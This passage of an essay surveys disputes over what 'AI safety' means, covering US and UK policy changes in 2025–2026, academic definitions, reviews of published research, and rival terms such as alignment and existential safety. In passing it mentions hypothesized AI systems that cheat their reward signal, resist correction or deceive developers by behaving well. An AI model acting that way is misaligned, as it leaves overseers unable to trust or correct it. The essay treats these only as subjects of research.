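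The same research note mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) set out the case for the June order and also listed the order against ideological bias among Trump's achievements. Officials evidently saw a chatbot's politics and its ability to break into a power company as separate issues, and did not treat every AI danger as a liberal invention.

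The government's system for checking models was in worse shape. In April CAISI's new director lost the job within days of starting. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September 10.

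The vocabulary changed again on September 29, when Trump met the heads of several AI companies, including Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and announced what TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) called a voluntary AI safety pact. He asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) described an order from the same day that made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI.

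Trump had disliked the word "artificial" since at least July 2025, when he called the technology "pure genius". *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces the renaming through "supreme intelligence" and an online poll to an order under which the executive branch will "not acknowledge" the term "artificial intelligence". Musk promised to rename his AI unit to match. The order uses "superintelligence" to advertise "limitless opportunities", although people worried about extinction had for years used the word for what they feared.

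In October Trump appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that would consult consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

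By November the renamed center had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Critics feared that politics would shape its findings. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring it money.

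### Who paid for the confusion

Britain and the United States both dropped the word "safety" but kept their tests for weapons and cyberattacks, which suggests that the shared name had not badly damaged work on catastrophic risk. Work on bias suffered most clearly. Britain moved it out of its institute, and the United States turned it into a complaint against the companies.

Other kinds of content safety did better. Platform moderators deal with fraud and child abuse images every day, and Britain set up a new team to work on them. The deciding factor there seems to have been whether a harm was already a crime. A minister can defend a filter against child abuse images to voters of any party, but a rule about the ethnic mix of football players is controversial.

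David Krueger, who helped to lead research at the British institute in its early days, thinks that the Trump administration and parts of the technology industry used the association between safety and "wokeness" to dismiss widely held fears about unemployment, killer robots and human extinction. He thinks early safety work on language models made this easier because so much of it was aimed at racial and gender bias. Lutnick's statement is the best example of this dismissal, since he complained about censorship in response to a body that tested models for dangerous abilities.

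The American center's troubles are harder to blame on the word "safety." Lutnick complained about regulation and censorship together. Vice President JD Vance had told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that policies for growth should come before safety rules, an objection that would apply even if the field's name were clear. Trump had revoked Joe Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office, more than four months before Lutnick spoke. The center lost two directors and went quiet in 2026, as the administration was becoming more worried about dangerous models. A government that wants little regulation and few officials to carry it out would probably have produced much the same result. The censorship charge may have made that result easier to defend in public, but nobody has measured how much.

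Krueger isn't sure how well the attack worked, beyond prompting some people to say "AI security" instead, and he doesn't think confusion over the term has harmed the debate too badly. He also notes that later studies found models biased against conservatives, which gives both American parties a reason to want models tested for bias.

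## The dispute over what "AI safety" should cover

On March 5, 2024, a committee that advised the White House held a panel on what "AI safety" should cover. According to Albergotti, one attendee thought the industry increasingly wanted the term to cover more than physical threats. The attendee worried that this would lump content moderation, which is inherently political, with preventing biological weapons, which is not.

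### One name or several

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction from AI for more than a decade, told Albergotti that keeping AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI lend fairly needed different names. "It is usually wiser to think about different problems differently," he said. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, wanted people to name the danger they had in mind, so that someone worried about deepfakes would talk about deepfakes. Aguirre's rule is fairer because it would also require people who fear extinction to say so instead of claiming the general term "AI safety" for themselves.

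Albergotti sided with them and compared AI safety to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American agency that protects workers from physical harm. Few people would want that agency to also fight discrimination, retrain laid-off staff and cut carbon emissions. No single profession has time to deal with every effect of AI, and Albergotti thought that grouping them together would involve work on weapons in political fights it could otherwise avoid.

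Yudkowsky's two examples are very different, though, and giving each its own name would leave no obvious name for the work that falls between them. Anthropic's filters against weapons instructions, for example, are both content moderation and a defense against mass death.

Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, countered that "AI safety" had always been broad. In her account, academic researchers first defined the problem of safe algorithms, trust and safety teams built on their work, and the British government then tried to narrow the term by setting up an institute in 2023 to study technical questions about future systems. American policy kept the wider meaning. Around the same time, Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech that covered young people's mental health, fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers.

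Nelson is right that the work is old but probably wrong about the name. Albergotti reports that people who studied algorithmic bias and surveillance until recently saw themselves as working in entirely separate fields. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed fairness, privacy and abuse as neighboring subjects. But engineers talked about safety long before anyone applied the word to superintelligence, so the small group that borrowed it has a weak claim to stop others from borrowing it too.

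### A definition based on harm

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which definition of "AI safety" would be best, regardless of the term's history. They propose that research counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI.

They expect many researchers would agree with this if asked but don't follow it in practice. They distinguish the *manifest* concept, which people think they are applying, from the *operative* concept, which determines how they use the word. A researcher might say that AI safety means preventing harm from AI, then leave a study of biased lending off a list of safety papers. Wikipedia's entry on AI safety is similarly inconsistent. It defines the field by accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risk.

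The proposed definition is broad but doesn't cover every moral question about AI. For instance, it excludes much of the research on who may legitimately hold power and on new forms of political representation that AI might make possible, because neither topic is mainly about reducing harm.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think one purpose of a definition is to explain why the research that everybody already counts as AI safety belongs together. They argue that a definition limited to future catastrophes does this badly, because most technical work uses existing models and would be much the same whatever danger it was meant to prevent. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because it learned from text containing both. A definition limited to engineering also fails, because it would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would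 seek power.

The other purpose is to help reduce harm. They imagine three research communities. The first chooses projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent, the second considers only future catastrophes, and the third accepts only engineering methods. They conclude that the first, unrestricted community would prevent the most harm. They also think the second would favor insiders. For example, if two teams ran similar experiments on a current model, only the team that tied its results to future systems would get credit for safety research.

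The comparison is partly circular. Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that their preferred community chooses projects by the harm they would prevent, so it is almost bound to do at least as well at preventing harm. Real funders have no reliable estimates of this kind and may prefer projects whose results they can see. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that technical work is much easier to do, and to assess, on systems that already exist. Under a broad label, this advantage could draw money away from work on future catastrophes even if that work would prevent more harm. They answer that catastrophic risks would still get priority if they deserved it, just not automatically, and they suspect that work on these risks does not have more merit than the rest.

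Different problems may also need people with different skills. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) notes that safety and security often call for different expertise and methods, and the same is surely true of payment fraud and deceptive models. This objection does not refute the definition, because one field can include different kinds of specialists, as medicine includes surgeons and epidemiologists.

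But Harding and Kirk-Giannini also want AI companies to stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, which doesn't follow from the definition. A company could agree that both teams work on safety and still keep them apart because their daily work differs, much as Google DeepMind separates Gemini Safety from its AGI team. The case for merging teams is stronger when they use the same tools, as with Anthropic's filters.

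### Measured from safety engineering

People who complain that "AI safety" has been diluted usually say that the term began with extinction and that milder concerns were added later. Fearnley and Habli (2025) take a different starting point in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*. They borrow the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it in 2016 to describe how words such as "bullying" had broadened in meaning. In the 1970s, bullying meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a more powerful child against a weaker one. The word crept vertically when people applied it to single or unintended acts, and horizontally when they applied it to behavior in offices and on the internet.

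Fearnley and Habli take their baseline from safety engineering, where a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They chose this definition because AI researchers have borrowed many of the discipline's methods, industrial standards for electronics and cars already rely on it, and engineers broadly agree on what it means. They find vertical creep in the recent attention to users' emotional wellbeing, including proposals to test models for offensive language and sexual content. They find horizontal creep in the addition of systemic injustice, such as biased hiring software, and of existential risk.

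People who say that content moderation diluted the original meaning of "AI safety" had already stretched the word "safety" beyond its meaning in safety engineering, which complicates their complaint.

People who treat existential risk as a safety problem could reply that extinction is death on the largest possible scale, and that preventing deaths has always been central to safety engineering. Fearnley and Habli's argument rests on existential risk being speculative and long-term, and on its including the loss of human agency, which is not a physical injury. Their argument is therefore convincing for a future in which people survive but no longer control their affairs, and less convincing for one in which a machine kills everyone.

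The choice of baseline also decides the answer.

| Starting point | Harms it covered | What then counts as an expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Safety engineering | Injury, death, damage to property and the environment | Bias, low mood, loss of human control |
| "AI safety" among people worried about superintelligence | Extinction and similar catastrophes | Car crashes, bias, offensive text |
| Trust and safety | Fraud and abuse by users | Accidents, machines with aims of their own |

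Concept creep, in Haslam's sense, happens to a single concept over time. But Fearnley and Habli acknowledge that they are partly comparing safety in general with AI safety in particular, so some of the widening they describe may come from different communities using the same word differently.

They don't judge whether the expansion is good overall. One benefit they expect is more specific safety cases. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Regulators and companies have used safety cases since the early decades of British nuclear power, mostly for physical harm. If "safety" can mean many things, whoever writes a safety case has to state which harms it covers and for whom.

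Defining "safety" broadly may leave the word with little meaning. After the 2023 AI summit in Britain, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that governments had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun".

At least one prominent agenda no longer includes the engineering examples that helped make the phrase "AI safety" respectable around 2015. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which more than 100 people met to discuss in May, covers general-purpose AI and explicitly leaves out self-driving cars.

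### What researchers publish as safety

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, tried to settle the scope of the field by reviewing published research. They searched two large indexes of academic papers for titles, abstracts and keywords that combined a term for AI, a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and terms for stages in a system's life, such as design or deployment. Their final search, on November 1, 2023, found 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They removed papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or were too specific to one application, which left 383.

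They sorted the papers into eight kinds of risk, listed here from the most common to the least:

- Noise and outliers: a system fails on messy or unusual data.
- Lack of monitoring: people cannot see how a system reaches its decisions or whether it breaks ethical or privacy rules.
- Misspecification: developers get a system's requirements or design wrong.
- Lack of control: a system's goals differ from what people want.
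- Unsafe exploration: a system does damage while it learns by trial and error.
- Adversarial attacks: someone tampers with a system's inputs or training data.
- Changing conditions: the world no longer resembles the data on which a system learned.
- Undesirable behavior: a system alters itself, cheats its reward signal or resists correction.

The few papers that discussed existential risk directly fell into the last group. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a continuation of ordinary technological safety. They also think equating it with existential risk drives away researchers who work on safety for other reasons, misleads the public, and makes people who doubt predictions of extinction resist safety measures in general.

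The review is good evidence that a large, practical body of safety research exists, but weaker evidence about what people mean by "AI safety". A search for "robust" and "machine learning" finds papers on mislabeled data by researchers who may never have used the term "AI safety". Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out the online forums where much of the catastrophic-risk community publishes, and acknowledged that this limits their findings. Fear of extinction may also have motivated papers on machines whose goals differ from ours, even if the papers don't mention it. None of the eight risks is offensive content, so the broad meaning that the review supports is quite different from the one chatbot companies use.

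In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) conclude nearly the opposite, that the narrow meaning has become dominant and is pushing aside concern about racism. They used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking papers on AI ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

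The two studies' findings differ mostly because they counted different things. Silva and Oduro defined safety as work on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe in highly capable systems. They put the reliability of ordinary models in a separate category, which would have included much of what Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh counted as safety. They also allowed each paper only one main subject, so a paper on discrimination would normally have counted as ethics. The definition therefore helped produce the gap, but it doesn't explain why so few safety papers mentioned race even in passing.

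### The search for another name

Some people in the catastrophic-risk community gave up on the term "AI safety" and tried to replace it. The most literal replacement was "AI existential safety", which David Krueger and others promoted because "AI safety" had become so broad. In a forum discussion called *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone*, Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, wrote that it was reasonable to use both terms, with "AI safety" for reducing any harm from AI and "AI existential safety" for preventing existential catastrophe.

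The term "existential safety" has mostly kept its meaning, but it hasn't displaced "AI safety". According to Krueger's *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, people again use "AI safety" as shorthand for existential safety, alongside its broader sense. The word "existential" can also be used more broadly. In a 2023 speech quoted in Wang's *Contesting AI Safety* (2024), Harris described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, and asked, "is that not existential for her?"

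"Alignment" has a longer history, and its early users disagree about what it first meant. Krueger, in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, traces it to the existential-risk community, but Christiano first encountered it in the computer scientist Stuart Russell's phrase "value alignment", which meant something like matching a machine's goals to human values. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, then called a system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". In 2017, at MIRI's suggestion, Christiano adopted the word for building systems that try to do what their operators want. Yudkowsky used it for all the research needed to make advanced AI turn out well. Christiano points out that all of these definitions are broader than not killing everyone.

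In *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?*, published in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, Nate Soares of MIRI preferred "alignment" to "safety", which seemed to suggest never taking risks, or building something harmless and useless. Soares still expected to need a new term soon, because "alignment" was sliding back on the "semantic treadmill". Following Yudkowsky, Soares would have called a human-level system "safe" if using it carried at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, which is very different from what a trust and safety manager would mean by the word.

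Krueger thought that the researcher who said they did "alignment" but not "that crazy safety stuff" might have said the opposite five years earlier. He considers the loose use of the word "alignment" dangerous. A company may call a model aligned because it usually follows instructions, and listeners may conclude that someone has verified its aims or that it would be safe to give it real power.

Christiano thinks the community, rather than outsiders, muddled the word by defining its terms badly and including disputed claims in the definitions. He uses "alignment" to mean training a model to follow instructions it already understands, and he counts teaching it to understand them as making it more capable. By that definition, much commercial chatbot training was alignment.

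Yudkowsky then promoted "AI notkilleveryoneism", a name that could not be mistaken for content moderation. MIRI (2023) published an essay on an overlooked kind of "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment)" problem. The parentheses suggest that readers still needed the old word to understand the new one. Christiano liked the joke as a name for the narrow problem of stopping an AI from deliberately killing everyone.

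The name has kept its meaning, largely because few people adopted it. It also commits its users to a particular forecast, so it doesn't suit anyone who expects a takeover that leaves survivors. Critics complained that the movement had disowned its old names without agreeing on a usable new one, which left critics with "doomers", a word they knew was rude.

Others in the community suggested "security", which sounded more prestigious and came with an established body of knowledge about defending systems. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) makes the usual distinction, that safety concerns unintended failures and security concerns deliberate attacks. In an online exchange about the word, someone explained that boat security keeps thieves from taking the boat, while boat safety keeps people from falling off. Another replied that with advanced AI the boat itself is thinking, so neither description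 fits.

In practice, researchers and officials often use "safety" and "security" interchangeably, and the *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use as a safety problem. Governments have since put "security" in the name of one institute and removed "safety" from the name of another, but this hasn't made the boundary much clearer.

*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) instead distinguishes safety from security. It treats safety as a property of the whole system, including the people who use it, that depends on how much risk a society will tolerate. Security means enforcing a policy that the system's owner has written, often around a single component. For example, a gun locked in a cabinet is secure, but a society is safe only if people don't get shot.

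Singhal argues that, by this test, the big developers' safety frameworks provide security. The companies set the thresholds and then judge whether their own precautions are sufficient. A company could answer that its thresholds refer to real deaths and damage, as OpenAI's definition of catastrophe does. Singhal accepts that such measures can reduce risk but objects that the public has no say in how much risk is acceptable.

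### Where the sides part

Researchers on both sides accept that some of their methods overlap. Roytburg and Miller (2025) give two examples in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. "Transparency" in AI ethics and "interpretability" in AI safety are both attempts to make opaque models understandable, and "accountability" and "scalable oversight" both depend on reliable human supervision.

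Researchers disagree about whether safety methods developed on today's systems will work on much more capable ones. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, expects safety to improve step by step, as it did in aviation, where decades of learning from failures turned early aircraft inspections into modern airworthiness rules. But people survived plane crashes to investigate them, and might not survive an AI catastrophe. Krueger worries that current techniques may break down once a system is clever enough to deceive its developers by behaving well. If the methods do carry over, a broad field does little harm to the catastrophic-risk community, because work on chatbots also prepares researchers for more dangerous systems. If they don't, that community has good reason to want its own field.

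So far the two groups have mostly worked apart. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences and classified them by keywords. Only 9.5% used vocabulary from both fields, and 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The few links between the fields depend heavily on a small number of people and papers. Still, 51% of researchers with at least two papers had used both vocabularies.

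The two sides can share methods more easily than funding. Critics of the catastrophic-risk community say it diverts talent and funding from people AI is already harming, which Roytburg and Miller call the "distraction argument". Its counterpart, the "scoping argument", is that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to act on. Kasirzadeh thinks visible short-term benefits would help justify spending on distant dangers.

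That argument might persuade a legislature, but probably not someone like Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who has said that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Two people who agree on a definition of "AI safety" will still want to spend money differently if one puts the chance of extinction at 20% and the other puts it near zero.

The name also affects which experts governments consult. Harding and Kirk-Giannini fear that a narrow definition keeps specialists in bias and misinformation out of political discussions. Yudkowsky told Albergotti that most people who work on AI bias have scorned the risk of extinction, and guessed that they were trying to broaden every term for efforts to prevent extinction in order to kill those efforts. Nelson accused the British government of narrowing a term that others had established. Each side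 thinks the other is taking over its term, but none of them offered evidence of a plan to do so.

Wang sees an advantage in the ambiguity of "safety", which can serve as a *boundary object*, a loosely shared idea that lets groups cooperate without agreeing on a definition. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the term to cover civil rights, job losses and biological weapons. But the ambiguity causes difficulty when someone has to decide whether a particular model is safe, and Wang asks whose safety counts. A model could satisfy SB 1047, a 2024 California bill aimed at preventing mass casualties and huge financial losses, and still discriminate in ways that the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights warns against.

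AI companies mostly decide for themselves what "AI safety" should cover. Silva and Oduro found that most developers' frameworks set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but not for racial discrimination. The two exceptions are the chipmaker NVIDIA, which sends cases of "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee, and the Canadian developer Cohere, which includes discriminatory results from ordinary use among the harms it covers.
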